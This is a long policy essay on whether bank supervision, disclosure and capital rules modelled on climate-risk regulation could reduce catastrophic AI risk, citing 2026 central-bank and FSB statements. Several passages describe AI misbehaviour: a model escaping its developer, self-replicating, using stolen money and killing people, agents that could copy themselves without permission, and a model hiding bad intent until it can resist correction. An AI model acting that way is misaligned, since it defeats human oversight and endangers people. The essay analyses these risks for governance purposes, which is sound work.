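# Could Financial Stability Regulation Help Govern Catastrophic AI Risk?

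## Financial regulation, climate risk and the proposal for AI

Financial stability regulation consists of the rules and official checks governments use to try to keep banks, insurers and markets working through large losses. For most of its history it dealt with ordinary lending risks, such as recessions and borrowers who default. Since 2015 central banks and regulators have also applied it to climate change, reasoning that floods, lawsuits and a sudden move away from fossil fuels could cost financial firms money. A few researchers and officials have since suggested something similar for artificial intelligence. Under these proposals, companies that build the most capable AI models would have to disclose, or pay for, the risk that their models cause a catastrophe.

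### Who does what

A bank supervisor is a public authority that checks whether banks can pay what they owe. In Britain, this is the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), a part of the Bank of England that also supervises insurers. Its staff examine a bank's loans, its plans and the people who run it, and they can order it to hold more capital. This work is called prudential supervision, and it focuses on the bank's own finances. If a bank lends to a chemical plant, the supervisor checks whether the plant is likely to repay. Other authorities deal with any pollution the plant causes, and the bank supervisor becomes concerned only if the pollution threatens repayment, for example by leading to a lawsuit.

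A credit rating agency, such as Moody's or S&P, is a private company that publishes opinions on how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. The borrower usually pays for the opinion. A company that borrows $1 billion at 5 percent owes $50 million a year in interest. If a downgrade leads lenders to ask for 6 percent, the company owes $60 million.

A securities regulator polices what companies tell investors in their shares and bonds. In the United States, listed companies send the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) an annual report, quarterly reports and, within four business days of certain major events, a short notice called Form 8-K. Whether a company must disclose a fact often depends on whether the fact is "material". As Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues explain in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (2025), American courts ask whether a reasonable investor would very likely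 think the fact important, and for an uncertain event they weigh its probability against its size. A 1 percent chance of losing the whole company can therefore be material when the certain loss of a delivery van is not. The SEC does not judge whether a business is safe, and its rules allow a company to do something very dangerous as long as it tells its investors the truth about it.

### Four terms, with small numbers

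A capital requirement is the minimum share of a bank's assets that its owners must fund with their own money. If a bank has $100 of loans and the requirement is 8 percent, the owners must put in at least $8. If they put in the minimum, the bank borrows the other $92, mostly from depositors. The owners would bear all of a $5 loss on the loans, but a $10 loss would use up their $8 and leave the bank unable to repay all its depositors.

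Some loans are riskier than others, so regulators multiply each one by a risk weight before they apply the 8 percent requirement. A $100 loan with a weight of 100 percent requires $8 of the owners' money; at 50 percent it requires $4, and at 150 percent, $12. Owners' money generally costs a bank more than deposits do, so loans with high weights are more expensive to offer. According to Gulf Times' *The Federal Reserve's other problem*, the largest American banks' assets grew by almost half between 2015 and 2024, from $10.5 trillion to $15.5 trillion. Their risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital they need, grew by only about an eighth, from $6.09 trillion to $6.9 trillion. This is roughly what one would expect if banks steer towards assets with low weights.

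In a stress test, a supervisor writes a severe scenario and banks or insurers estimate what they would lose in it. Suppose the scenario is 10 percent unemployment and a crash in house prices, and our bank with $8 of capital estimates that it would lose $5, leaving $3. If the supervisor's minimum is $4, the bank must cut its dividend or raise new capital. Some stress tests have no such consequence and only show where the losses would fall.

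Researchers often use a method called difference-in-differences to test whether a rule changed anything. Suppose one country requires its companies to publish their emissions, and over three years those emissions fall from 100 to 90. Over the same period, emissions from similar companies in a neighbouring country without the rule fall from 100 to 96. The rule can then be credited with at most 6 points of the 10-point fall. Even that assumes emissions in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule, which nobody can check directly.

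### How climate change became a financial risk

On 29 September 2015, Mark Carney gave a speech to insurers at Lloyd's of London titled *Breaking the Tragedy of the Horizon*. Carney was governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. He began with the problem that the worst effects of climate change will arrive after the people who could prevent them have left office. Monetary policy looks two to three years ahead, credit ratings three to five years, and financial stability work about a decade. He warned that by the time climate change became a defining issue for financial stability, it might be too late.

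Carney then gave three ways in which the problem could reach finance before that.

Physical risks are losses from floods, storms and other weather. Annual insured losses from such events had already risen from about $10 billion in the 1980s to about $50 billion. In parts of the Caribbean, storms had left households without private insurance, after which mortgage lending dried up and house values collapsed.

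Liability risks arise when people who have suffered damage seek compensation from those they hold responsible. Carney compared them to asbestos claims, which analysts expected to cost insurers $85 billion in the United States alone. He admitted that climate lawsuits had mostly failed so far.

Transition risks come from the move to a low-carbon economy. If governments held warming to two degrees, companies could burn only between a fifth and a third of the world's proven reserves of oil, gas and coal. The rest would be worth very little, and the investors who had paid for it might all realize this at the same time.

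His proposals were fairly modest. He wanted an industry group to write a voluntary standard for disclosure, because nearly 400 schemes already existed and investors could not compare the results. Governments could add guidance on future carbon prices, and regulators could use stress tests to examine risks that grow with time. He flatly rejected changing the capital rules for banks and insurers to speed up the financing of a low-carbon economy, because he thought it dangerous to use financial stability rules for other ends. Anyone who proposes using bank capital rules against AI developers is therefore proposing the kind of measure that the founder of the climate model rejected.

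Six weeks later, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published its *Proposal for a disclosure task force on climate-related risks* (2015). The resulting Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) published its final recommendations in June 2017. Under them, a company describes who is responsible for climate risk (governance), how the risk affects its plans (strategy), how it identifies and manages the risk (risk management), and what it measures and aims for (metrics and targets). Carney reported in a speech, also published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), that by March 2019 the supporters included three-quarters of the world's systemically important banks and eight of the ten largest asset managers. A bank could endorse the recommendations without turning down any loans. Britain announced in 2020 that it would make disclosures of this kind compulsory across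 the economy by 2025. In October 2023 the TCFD declared its task complete and disbanded, and the FSB asked the IFRS Foundation, which oversees international accounting standards, to take over monitoring companies' progress.

Supervisors organised separately through the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), which eight central banks and supervisors founded in December 2017 and more than a hundred had joined by 2023. The network has no legal power, but its members share methods, and it publishes common climate scenarios so that a supervisor in a small country need not invent its own. In April 2019 the PRA became the first supervisor to set out what it expected of banks and insurers on climate, in Supervisory Statement 3/19. Firms had to give a named senior manager responsibility for climate risk, build it into their risk management, run scenarios and disclose what they found. In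 July 2020 the PRA wrote to firms, giving them until the end of 2021 to comply. The Bank of England ran its first climate scenario exercise in 2021, and in March 2023 it was still working out how far capital rules could capture climate risk.

Not everyone thought that this was a sensible use of financial regulators. The economist John Cochrane wanted to call a 2021 essay on the subject "an answer in search of a question", as he recalls in *Climate risk to the financial system* (2021). From the other side, the geographer Brett Christophers objected that regulators were leaning on disclosure and market discipline, the very mechanisms that had failed in the financial crisis of 2008. (Some authorities have backed away from parts of the programme since 2025.)

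### What counts as an AI catastrophe

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that an AI system causes mass death or damage on a national or global scale through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. The relevant companies are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models.

In the first, attackers use a frontier model to find flaws in software that hundreds of banks, hospitals and power companies rent from the same few suppliers, and they take it all down at once for weeks. Andrew Bailey, who now holds both of Carney's old posts, has told financial firms and technology providers to prepare for similar disruption that hits many firms or shared technology simultaneously. Martin (2026) notes in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* that the warning followed evaluations in which advanced models had themselves taken unauthorised actions against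 outside computer systems.

In the second, a small group with some laboratory training gets a model to guide it through making a pathogen that spreads easily, and several million people die.

A model that had escaped human control could cause either the cyberattack or the pandemic without a human attacker. An argument based on financial stability is much stronger for the cyberattack, because banks would be among the first victims. In the pandemic, bank losses would be a side effect, and almost everyone would consider the millions of deaths the main harm.

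Much of what central banks write about AI concerns neither case. The IMF's *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (2026) covers risks such as trading systems that all react to the same news and cause a sudden crash. Regulators also worry that AI shares are overpriced. Both are real financial risks, but a supervisor could handle them perfectly without making a frontier model any safer.

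### Who has proposed copying the climate model

The comparison reached AI policy researchers partly through Holden Karnofsky, whose *Seeking (Paid) Case Studies on Standards* (2023) offered money from the foundation Open Philanthropy for studies of how other industries came to accept safety standards. He thought finance was promising because financial risks, like those of AI, are hard to understand and assess. He also asked for studies of failures, such as credit ratings before 2008, when the agencies misjudged the danger and institutions that were supposed to be cautious relied on them. One of the resulting studies covers the history of climate-risk regulation in Britain. Its author believed that many of its lessons could apply to AI, but the study does not discuss AI. Karnofsky had not yet written up his own conclusions when he published the collection as *Case studies on social-welfare-based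 standards in various industries* (2024).

Others have approached the idea through corporate reporting. Witzel and Bhargava (2023), in *AI-Related Risk*, argued for overseeing AI through ESG, the environmental, social and governance criteria some investors use to judge companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *New rules?* (2024) drew lessons for AI from several regulated fields, including British carbon emissions.

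The nearest thing to a set of "AI-related financial disclosures" is the Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft for testing from a non-profit whose partners include AI companies and civil society groups. It has the same four-part structure as the TCFD recommendations. A company would describe, for instance, what its board knows about AI risk, what would trigger the board's attention, how contracts divide liability between it and its customers, and what incidents have occurred. The draft is voluntary, and Partnership on AI says it creates no new standard; companies would use it to fill in reports they already write. It draws on *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell, 2025), which reviews what 50 companies, half of them in technology, disclose about AI.

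Partnership on AI's draft accepts either of two definitions of materiality, depending on the law and the standard that a company follows. The choice matters a lot for catastrophic risk. Under financial materiality, a company reports what affects its own value or an investor's decision. Under double materiality, which the European Union's reporting standards use, it also reports the harm that it does to others. A developer that would go bankrupt after the first $50 billion of damage has a financial reason to consider that $50 billion, but its shareholders would lose no more if the total were $10 trillion than if it were $60 billion. Only double materiality clearly covers the damage beyond $50 billion. The draft's prompts that come closest to addressing catastrophe mention unknown risks and business relationships with implications for global or national security.

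Strauss and colleagues modeled their proposal on the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule and left out climate. They want a special Form 8-K notice for serious AI incidents and a standing section on AI in the annual report. They also explain better than most how disclosure should work, which is by lowering the cost of capital for companies that govern AI well and raising it for those that don't. In the same period, an SEC advisory committee drafted a non-binding recommendation on AI, which Bloomberg Law described in *Corporate AI Risks Unclear Absent SEC Aid, Agency Advisers Say* (2025). Companies would define AI, disclose how they use it and explain how their boards oversee it. A commentator in The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025) liked the plan but complained that it did not expressly require companies to disclose the risks.

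There is less on the prudential side. In *Addressing Novel Risks, Strengthening Finance, and Building Resilience in ASEAN+3*, Bingler and Durrani (2025) list advances in AI alongside climate change and ageing populations as "novel risks". They recommend that supervisors in East and Southeast Asia adjust capital buffers and the risk weights of assets that add to the financial system's exposure to such risks. This is about as close as anyone in official circles has come to proposing the full climate toolkit for AI. But nearly all of the detailed analysis concerns climate and nature, and the paper treats AI as a broad economic upheaval rather than considering a catastrophe caused by a particular model.

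Peter Chatwell, a former trader who now works on explainable AI, would impose the capital requirement on AI developers instead of banks. In *Frontier AI lab misalignment risk*, he sketches a scale based on how dangerous a model is and how easily it can be checked. The developer of a narrow system with formally verified outputs would set aside 1 to 3 percent of its revenue from the model. The developer of a highly capable model whose reasoning nobody can verify would set aside 20 to 35 percent or more, which means at least $2 billion on revenue of $10 billion. Chatwell offers these percentages only as an illustration. A reader objected that banks hold capital because they pose direct financial risks, while people who worry about misaligned AI mostly worry about extinction. Chatwell agreed that the other harms matter more than the money, but replied that money is the part policymakers can act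 on and probably their only leverage.

Lawfare's *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* borrows from a different part of finance. It proposes an industry-funded body under government supervision, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. The new body could set safety requirements that a model must meet before release.

An NGFS for AI does not appear to exist, and no official task force has done for AI what the TCFD did for climate. This is a little surprising, because similar task forces already cover nature and, as ESG Today reports in *TISFD Launches Proposed Framework for Reporting on Human Rights, Social Impact*, inequality. The closest equivalent to a network is the FSB. Claims Journal (2026) reported that in April 2026 the FSB was collecting information from its members on Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, to share among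 regulators and central bankers. The FSB later published *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026), which announced a letter from Bailey to the G20's finance ministers. Bailey called on governments to support the safe release of models and on financial firms to be ready to recover from attacks. The FSB added that it was considering what it could do within its own mandate. Bailey in effect treated model release as a problem for governments to solve, and did not suggest that banks and investors should discipline the developers.

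Nobody seems to have set out the full argument for how bank supervision could make AI safer. The most developed work is about disclosure and hardly addresses catastrophic risk, while the work that focuses most clearly on catastrophe consists of sketches.

### The argument in five premises

Put together from those pieces, it would go like this:

1. The risk of an AI catastrophe is a financial risk, because the catastrophe would cause losses to banks, insurers and investors.
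2. Financial supervisors have the authority to act on that risk.
3. Someone can measure the risk and put a price on it.
4. The tools of financial regulation pass that price, or the information behind it, on to the developers.
5. The developers then act more safely.

In a hypothetical example, a bank lends $1 billion to a frontier developer. The bank's supervisor decides that a catastrophe could wipe out the developer and hurt the bank (premise 1), finds that the law allows it to respond (premise 2), and judges the danger large enough to raise the loan's risk weight from 100 to 150 percent (premise 3). At a capital requirement of 8 percent, the bank must then fund at least $120 million of the loan with its owners' money, up from $80 million. If that money costs the bank ten percentage points a year more than deposits do, the extra $40 million costs it $4 million a year, and it may try to add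 0.4 percentage points to the developer's interest rate (premise 4). This slightly raises the developer's cost of capital, meaning the return that it must offer to lenders and shareholders. To lower it again, the developer tests its next model for longer before release (premise 5).

That last step works only if longer testing would lower the rate. A supervisor that raised the weight equally for every AI company would make AI more expensive to build but give no developer a reason to be more careful than its rivals. Premise 3 therefore requires more than it first seems to, because someone must be able to tell a safer developer from a more dangerous one, and the developer must believe that they can. Climate regulators could use tonnes of carbon dioxide, a crude measure of financial risk but one that an auditor can check. AI has no equivalent yet, and Partnership on AI concedes that metrics for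 AI's effects are at an early stage and that many of those effects are not suited to quantification.

The argument also depends on every premise being true. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, all of them would be true about one time in three. A defender can fairly answer that the premises need not hold perfectly, since even a weak push towards safety might justify the modest cost of a disclosure rule. Carney also hoped that disclosure would inform policymakers as well as investors. A report on how a developer handles its most dangerous models could be useful to a government that read it and was prepared to act, even if the report had no effect on interest rates.

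## Whether an AI catastrophe counts as a financial risk

Taken literally, the first premise is hard to deny. Any disaster that kills enough people or stops enough businesses will leave some loans unpaid, so banks, insurers and investors would lose money in an AI catastrophe. For the argument to work, though, the financial loss also has to grow with the harm. If a disaster that killed millions cost banks about as much as a week without card payments, a supervisor who looked only at banks would have no special reason to prevent it. The premise weakens as the death toll rises, which is a problem for anyone whose main concern is preventing mass deaths.

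### Materiality and transmission channels

Financial materiality, the narrower of the two tests, concerns only a company's value and its investors, so whether a harm counts can depend on who pays for it. Suppose a developer's model recommends the wrong drug doses and fifty patients die. If the contract makes the hospital responsible for the model's errors, the developer may lose little more than a customer, and the deaths may not be material to its investors. If a court orders the developer to pay $5 billion, the deaths are material. Under double materiality, they are material regardless of the contract's terms.

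Bank supervisors apply something much closer to the narrow test. Like the chemical plant's pollution, the fifty deaths would concern a supervisor only if they threatened a bank, an insurer or the whole financial system.

A transmission channel is the route by which an event outside finance becomes a loss inside it. Carney's physical, liability and transition risks are three examples. One loss at one bank is rarely a danger to the system, so supervisors also ask how it could spread. In a policy note on AI, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues list five features of finance that let it do so:

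- Banks promise to return deposits at any time but lend the money out for years, so frightened customers can drain a bank of cash (liquidity mismatch).
- Many firms own the same assets or rely on the same supplier, and one shock hits them all (common exposures).
- Firms owe each other money through networks that nobody can fully map (interconnectedness).
- Some services, such as payment systems, have no ready replacement (lack of substitutability).
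- Firms that have borrowed heavily can fail after a small fall in the value of what they own (leverage).

### A cyberattack that disables several banks

Defence against hackers has long relied on delay. A researcher who finds a software flaw tells the maker, which often has up to 90 days to write a repair, called a patch, before the flaw becomes public. Attackers then need time to turn the flaw into a working attack, and banks use that time to install the patch. The European Systemic Risk Board, which watches over the EU's financial system as a whole, describes in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) how frontier models remove this delay. Such a model can find the flaw itself. It can also study a newly released patch, work out what it repairs, and write an attack on everyone who has not yet installed it, in hours rather than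 weeks.

Because banks use much of the same software, one flaw can let attackers into several of them at once. Customers of the affected banks cannot pay bills or withdraw cash, and some of them move their money elsewhere when service returns. Suppose a bank has $92 of deposits and $8 of capital, which is its owners' money, and it has lent out $90 and kept $10 in cash. If customers withdraw $20, the bank uses up its cash and must find another $10. If it sells loans quickly at 80 cents on the dollar, it must sell $12.50 of them and loses $2.50. Its capital falls from $8 to $5.50 even though every borrower is still paying.

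The ESRB goes further, describing three hypothetical scenarios without assigning them probabilities. In the mildest, criminals use frontier models to rob smaller banks and crypto firms. Depositors leave for larger banks, rating agencies downgrade the smaller ones, and their borrowing costs rise. In the worst, a hostile state attacks the systems that complete payments and securities trades, spreads false information to frighten the public, and then leaks the model so that other hackers can join in.

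Widespread software failures can also happen without an attacker. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and the ESRB cites estimates that it cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion. Frontier models could make such accidents more common by finding so many flaws that need patching. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its usual rate, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). In his *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (2026), Bailey warned the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee that the rush to install so many patches could itself become a systemic risk. However, the CrowdStrike outage did not set off a financial crisis, so a costly failure of shared software does not necessarily cause one.

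Even in this case, the closest to a financial regulator's usual work, a financial measure leaves out most of the victims. The Bank of England notes that cyber disruption elsewhere in the economy could reach banks by cutting companies' income and their ability to repay debts. If a hospital lost its computers for a month, such a measure would include its unpaid loans but not the deaths of patients during the outage.

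The losses also fall on the banks, which is a problem for the five-premise argument. Unless a court holds the developer responsible or its customers leave, the attack may not be financially material to the company that built the model. A supervisor's obvious response is to make banks harder to attack and quicker to recover. The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (2026) argues for government involvement partly on the ground that private incentives to manage cyber risk are too weak, since a breach at one firm can spread to others through shared providers. The same reasoning would apply to a developer whose model makes the breach possible, but a rule for banks does not change the developer's incentives.

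### An accident that bankrupts one developer

Suppose a developer's model is controlling several chemical plants and causes explosions that destroy a port city. The losses reach the developer through Carney's liability channel when survivors and insurers sue. The courts find the developer liable, and it cannot pay.

Suppose the developer has assets worth $40 billion and owes banks $10 billion. Courts award victims $200 billion in damages, and the victims rank equally with the banks in the bankruptcy. Claims now total $210 billion, so each creditor receives about 19 cents on the dollar. The banks recover about $1.9 billion and lose about $8.1 billion, and the shareholders lose their entire investment.

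If the damage had been $2 trillion instead, the banks would have received about 2 cents on the dollar and lost $9.8 billion. Ten times the harm would have added only $1.7 billion to their losses. The risk is material to the lenders, but almost all the additional harm would fall on people who never lent the developer anything.

The loss may also be too small to worry a supervisor much. If twenty banks, each with $100 billion of capital, split the $8.1 billion equally, each loses about 0.4 percent of its capital. The bankruptcy would threaten the financial system only if it spread in one of two ways. Investors might decide that other developers face similar lawsuits and sell their shares and bonds too, or financial firms might find that they cannot work without the bankrupt company's model. *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the European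 Central Bank's conclusion about this kind of dependence, which is that firms relying on the same few AI providers share a risk even when they use the technology for different tasks. For example, one bank's credit scoring and another's fraud detection could stop at the same time. A court would presumably try to keep the service running while it looked for a buyer, but it might not if the model had just destroyed a city.

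All of this depends on the developer being made to pay for the harm. Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that authorities might give AI providers "skin in the game", so that they lose their own money when things go wrong. They add that the law would first have to make clear who is responsible when an AI system contributes to harm. Without clear responsibility, the explosions are still a disaster for the city and its insurers, but the developer's lenders may be repaid in full.

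A supervisor can also easily reduce banks' potential losses by telling them to lend less to AI developers. If banks cut these loans from $10 billion to $1 billion, they can lose at most $1 billion on them, but the port city is in as much danger as before.

### Loss of human control with mass death

In the worst of these cases, a model running on its developer's computers copies itself to servers outside the company's control and pays for them with stolen money. People are an obstacle to the goal it is pursuing, so it causes a pandemic, or shuts down power and water for long enough to kill very large numbers of people.

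Financial methods could still measure the damage from a catastrophe at the lower end of the range. A life insurer with a million customers, each insured for $100,000, might expect 5,000 of them to die in a normal year and so plan to pay out $500 million. If the catastrophe killed another 2 percent, the insurer would owe an extra $2 billion, which would make it insolvent if it had $1.5 billion of capital. Some mortgages would also go unpaid because the borrowers had died, businesses would default because they had lost staff and customers, and governments would borrow heavily. A supervisor could describe all of this in a stress test using existing concepts.

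Financial loss is a poor measure of how bad a disaster is. Deaths affect the financial system through insurance claims, unpaid debts and lost spending. A million deaths in a poor country with little insurance and few foreign loans might therefore cost the world's banks less than a week-long failure of London's payment system, though few people would consider the outage worse.

The most severe AI catastrophes can't be meaningfully measured as financial risks. A bank's shareholders can lose no more than they put in, and extra capital is useless if the courts, the currency and most of the bank's customers are gone.

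When financial economists write about losing control of AI, they usually mean something smaller than a catastrophe. Cecchetti and colleagues use the phrase for a financial system in which AI creates connections between firms that no human can see, and which comes to depend on the preferences of the companies that supply the AI. That would be a serious problem for a regulator, but it doesn't involve anyone dying.

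### A crash in AI shares is a separate risk

Official warnings about AI and financial stability are often about the price of AI companies. Investors have paid a great deal for their shares, the companies have borrowed heavily to build data centres, and if profits disappoint, both the shares and the debt could lose much of their value. Milliken and Seers's report on the Bank of England's assessment, *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI*, puts this danger in the same sentence as banks' growing vulnerability to cyberattacks. Readers could easily take the two for parts of one problem.

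A crash in AI shares and an AI catastrophe have almost opposite causes. The shares would crash if the technology earned less than investors expect, perhaps because it stopped improving. A catastrophe becomes more likely if the technology keeps improving faster than anyone's ability to control it, and investors may well profit greatly until it happens. An accident could also trigger a crash, as in the bankruptcy example, but most crashes would have other causes.

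The remedies differ too. Suppose a bank has lent $10 billion to companies that build data centres, and its supervisor makes it cut this to $2 billion. A collapse in AI profits would then hurt the bank far less, but the models in the data centres would be as capable and as poorly understood as before. Any effect on safety would have to come from making finance scarcer and more expensive for developers, and whether that changes how they behave is a separate question.

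Financial authorities mostly keep the two risks apart. The Bank of England covers them in separate chapters. In the one on AI investment, it finds that AI companies' borrowing is growing at an unprecedented pace and through increasingly complex and opaque forms of debt, and it warns that financial firms may not know how exposed they are to it. In *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (2026), Tobias Adrian of the IMF asked central bankers two questions in June: whether AI valuations are a systemic risk, and how AI is changing the business of finance. Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, warned in November that European households could lose savings in funds that had bought AI shares and bonds, as The Brussels Times reported in *European Central Bank warns rush toward AI could prove costly for investors* (2026). On the same day, dpa-AFX reported his separate warning about cyber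 risk in *EZB-Vize warnt vor wachsenden Cyberrisiken durch KI* (2026). Official statements about valuations don't count as support for the first premise.

### What financial authorities said in 2026

Of all these officials, Bailey came closest to asking the developers for something. When the FSB published his letter to the G20 on 31 August, it stressed that he wanted countries to support safe model release "as a priority". In a separate summary, the FSB added that this should happen globally. Seers reported for Reuters that Bailey complained that many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models.

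Bailey's stated reason is about cyberattacks. In the passage printed in Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, he wrote that frontier AI could change "the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" and so undermine confidence across markets, especially because finance depends on a few large technology suppliers. The remedy is broader than the reason, however. A government that made a developer hold back a dangerous model until it was safer would be protecting people from more than bank hackers. (The letter's concerns about share prices and leverage are a different matter and would call for different measures.)

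The Bank of England examined the cyber risk in more detail, setting out three scenarios that depend on how much further models improve, how soon attackers get them, and how quickly firms repair their systems. In the best case, defenders keep up but come to rely on a few AI companies to do so. In the middle case, large banks cope, but problems reach them through smaller suppliers that many of them share. In the worst case, known but unrepaired flaws accumulate until an attack or an emergency shutdown causes disruption that spreads through payments and trading. Bailey told Parliament in July that success in simulations did not yet prove that models could beat well-defended targets, but he warned against counting on such limits to last.

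The same chapter contains one piece of evidence about loss of control. The Bank cites the research organisation METR, which concluded in May that AI agents working inside leading AI companies plausibly had the means to start running copies of themselves without permission, though not robustly. The Bank uses this finding to gauge how reliable the models would be as hackers, and does not discuss what would follow if they managed to run such copies. Its discussion of frontier AI's effects "beyond cyber risk" covers payments, trading and the possibility that quantum computing will also advance faster than expected.

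In Venice on 17 June, Christine Lagarde, the president of the ECB, called for global governance of AI along the lines of the Cold War agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons. The Next Web's *ECB's Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises* (2026) and a Hong Kong newspaper report, 信報財經新聞's *拉加德警告AI對金融穩定構成巨大風險*, both paraphrase her, so little should rest on the exact wording. Non-proliferation controls who gets the weapon, and that approach would bear on all three cases. But she described the danger as a financial crisis, and the measures she announced were for banks. The ECB had tested 109 of them against a severe cyberattack and would write to their chief executives about investing in resilience. By November, according to EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026), cyber threats were her main immediate worry.

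Only Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, talked about people dying. *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that in October she compared AI to a Formula 1 car that might leave the track and kill spectators, and asked how to put up barriers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who sat on the same panel, thought this too mild and suggested a race at night, possibly without brakes. A metaphor used on a conference panel does not commit the IMF to any action. When Georgieva spoke to central bankers at Beijing's joint conference with the IMF on 3 December, her list of financial risks was more conventional. *IMF总裁：AI狂飙时代，货币政策与金融防线如何重塑？* (葛, 2026) records leverage, high valuations, AI companies financing one another, cyber threats, and trading agents that all move together. She also asked whether existing tools such as capital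 requirements are strong and broad enough for the speed of AI.

A BIS Bulletin describes how frontier models could turn hacking into a threat to the whole financial system, since banks and payment systems are among the most heavily attacked and tightly connected parts of the economy. According to Central Banking's *AI may be going too far, too fast* (2026), Cornelia Holthausen of the ECB warned in November of "multiple risks to financial stability" from rapid technological advances, but that phrase is too general to assign to any one case.

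| Statement in 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|
| ESRB, July | Cyberattack |
| Bank of England, July | Cyberattack; separately, AI shares and debt |
| BIS Bulletin | Cyberattack |
| FSB chair's letter, August | Cyberattack, with a call for safe model release; separately, AI shares and leverage |
| Lagarde in June, reported by The Next Web | Cyberattack and financial crisis, with a comparison to arms control |
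| Georgieva in October, reported by Kurtenbach | Deaths caused by AI, as a metaphor |
| Holthausen in November, reported by Central Banking | No particular case |
| Georgieva in December, reported by 葛 | Cyberattack; separately, AI valuations and borrowing |

None of the sources in the table discusses the case of a developer going bankrupt after an accident. This is odd, because that case most closely resembles the liability risk that Carney described in 2015, and it gives lenders the clearest reason to ask a developer about safety.

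### The objection that extinction is not a financial event

A reader told Chatwell that people worried about misaligned AI mostly worry about extinction, which is a problem for treating AI catastrophe as a financial risk. If everyone dies, there are no creditors to repay and no depositors to protect. No interest rate could compensate a lender for extinction, which is one reason it has no market price. Critics can add that the financial description gets the moral priorities backwards, because keeping banks solvent is the wrong reason to prevent human extinction.

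A defender can accept all of this, because the same failures can lead to both small and very large disasters. The Bank of England lists some of these failures when it explains that criminals might get hold of a frontier model through theft, a leak or users getting round its safeguards. Security that stops a thief from copying a model also makes it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere. To attack a well-defended bank unaided, a model has to carry out a long plan, use tools and recover from its mistakes, and it would need the same abilities to escape its developer and stay hidden.

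Suppose, using invented numbers, that poor security at a developer creates a 10 percent chance of a theft that leads to a $20 billion outage, and a 0.1 percent chance of a theft that leads to millions of deaths. If a lender insists on better security only because of the outage, and this halves both chances, the lender has also halved the risk of mass death.

This argument seems right, but it works only if the lender or regulator acts on the cause. A bank can protect itself from the outage by keeping better backups, which leaves the chance of mass death at 0.1 percent. A developer under financial pressure may also fix only the failures that cost its lenders money, for example by making its model refuse requests to attack banks but not requests for help with pathogens. And some of the worst scenarios come without small warnings. A model that behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist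 correction would have a perfect record with its insurers up to that point.

Safe release, the only remedy in the table that applies to developers, would also miss part of the problem. METR's finding concerned agents working inside AI companies, where a model can do harm before it is released. Most of the other measures apply to banks. The ESRB says an effective response has to include AI providers, but in their joint statement in May, the British authorities told financial firms to fix flaws faster, monitor their suppliers and prepare to recover. The Bank of England is now considering whether some firms should be able to rebuild their systems from empty machines. This would help in almost any cyberattack, but it wouldn't change developers' own precautions.

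## What authority financial supervisors have over AI developers

Bank supervisors have great power over banks but very little over the companies that banks lend to. The argument's second premise is that supervisors have the authority to act on catastrophic AI risk. Whether that is true depends on how they could use their power over banks to influence an AI developer.

Financial supervisors can influence AI developers indirectly, by giving orders to banks and insurers and hoping that these firms pass some of the requirements on to the developers they finance or buy from. They can also oversee a developer directly as a supplier, because many banks would be in trouble if its service stopped or hackers got into it.

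### Orders to banks

The indirect route has the firmer legal footing, since supervisors already tell banks which risks to study and can penalize those that don't. In November 2025 the ECB made the Spanish bank Abanca pay €187,650 for missing a deadline to assess its climate and environmental risks. The sum was small, but it showed banks that the ECB would enforce the requirement. But the ECB did not tell Abanca to lend less to polluters, and a bank that finished its assessment on time could keep lending to them as before.

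Supervisors used the same kind of power over AI in 2026, mostly to deal with hacking. In July the ECB gave banks until 31 October to close gaps in their defences against AI-assisted attacks. The order covered the European units of JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks*). *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators have been asking banks whether they use Chinese technology and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. The second question is about loss of control, but only of systems the bank itself runs.

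American regulators have been more reluctant to issue written guidance. During the year, federal agencies excluded agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) from their guidance. State attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

Developers are most likely to notice supervisors' indirect authority in their contracts with financial firms. On 31 July, the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets, published *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026). This joint statement warns that AI tools could quickly find and exploit flaws in infrastructure that many firms share. The law firm Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026) notes that the statement creates no new duties for developers, because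 it addresses their customers. But the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on technology risk in finance, already requires those customers' technology contracts to cover incident reports, rights of audit and inspection, and the customer's right to end the contract. A supplier that supports a critical function must also take part in tests that imitate a real attack. Goodwin expects banks to start asking developers how they govern model development and how their models fail.

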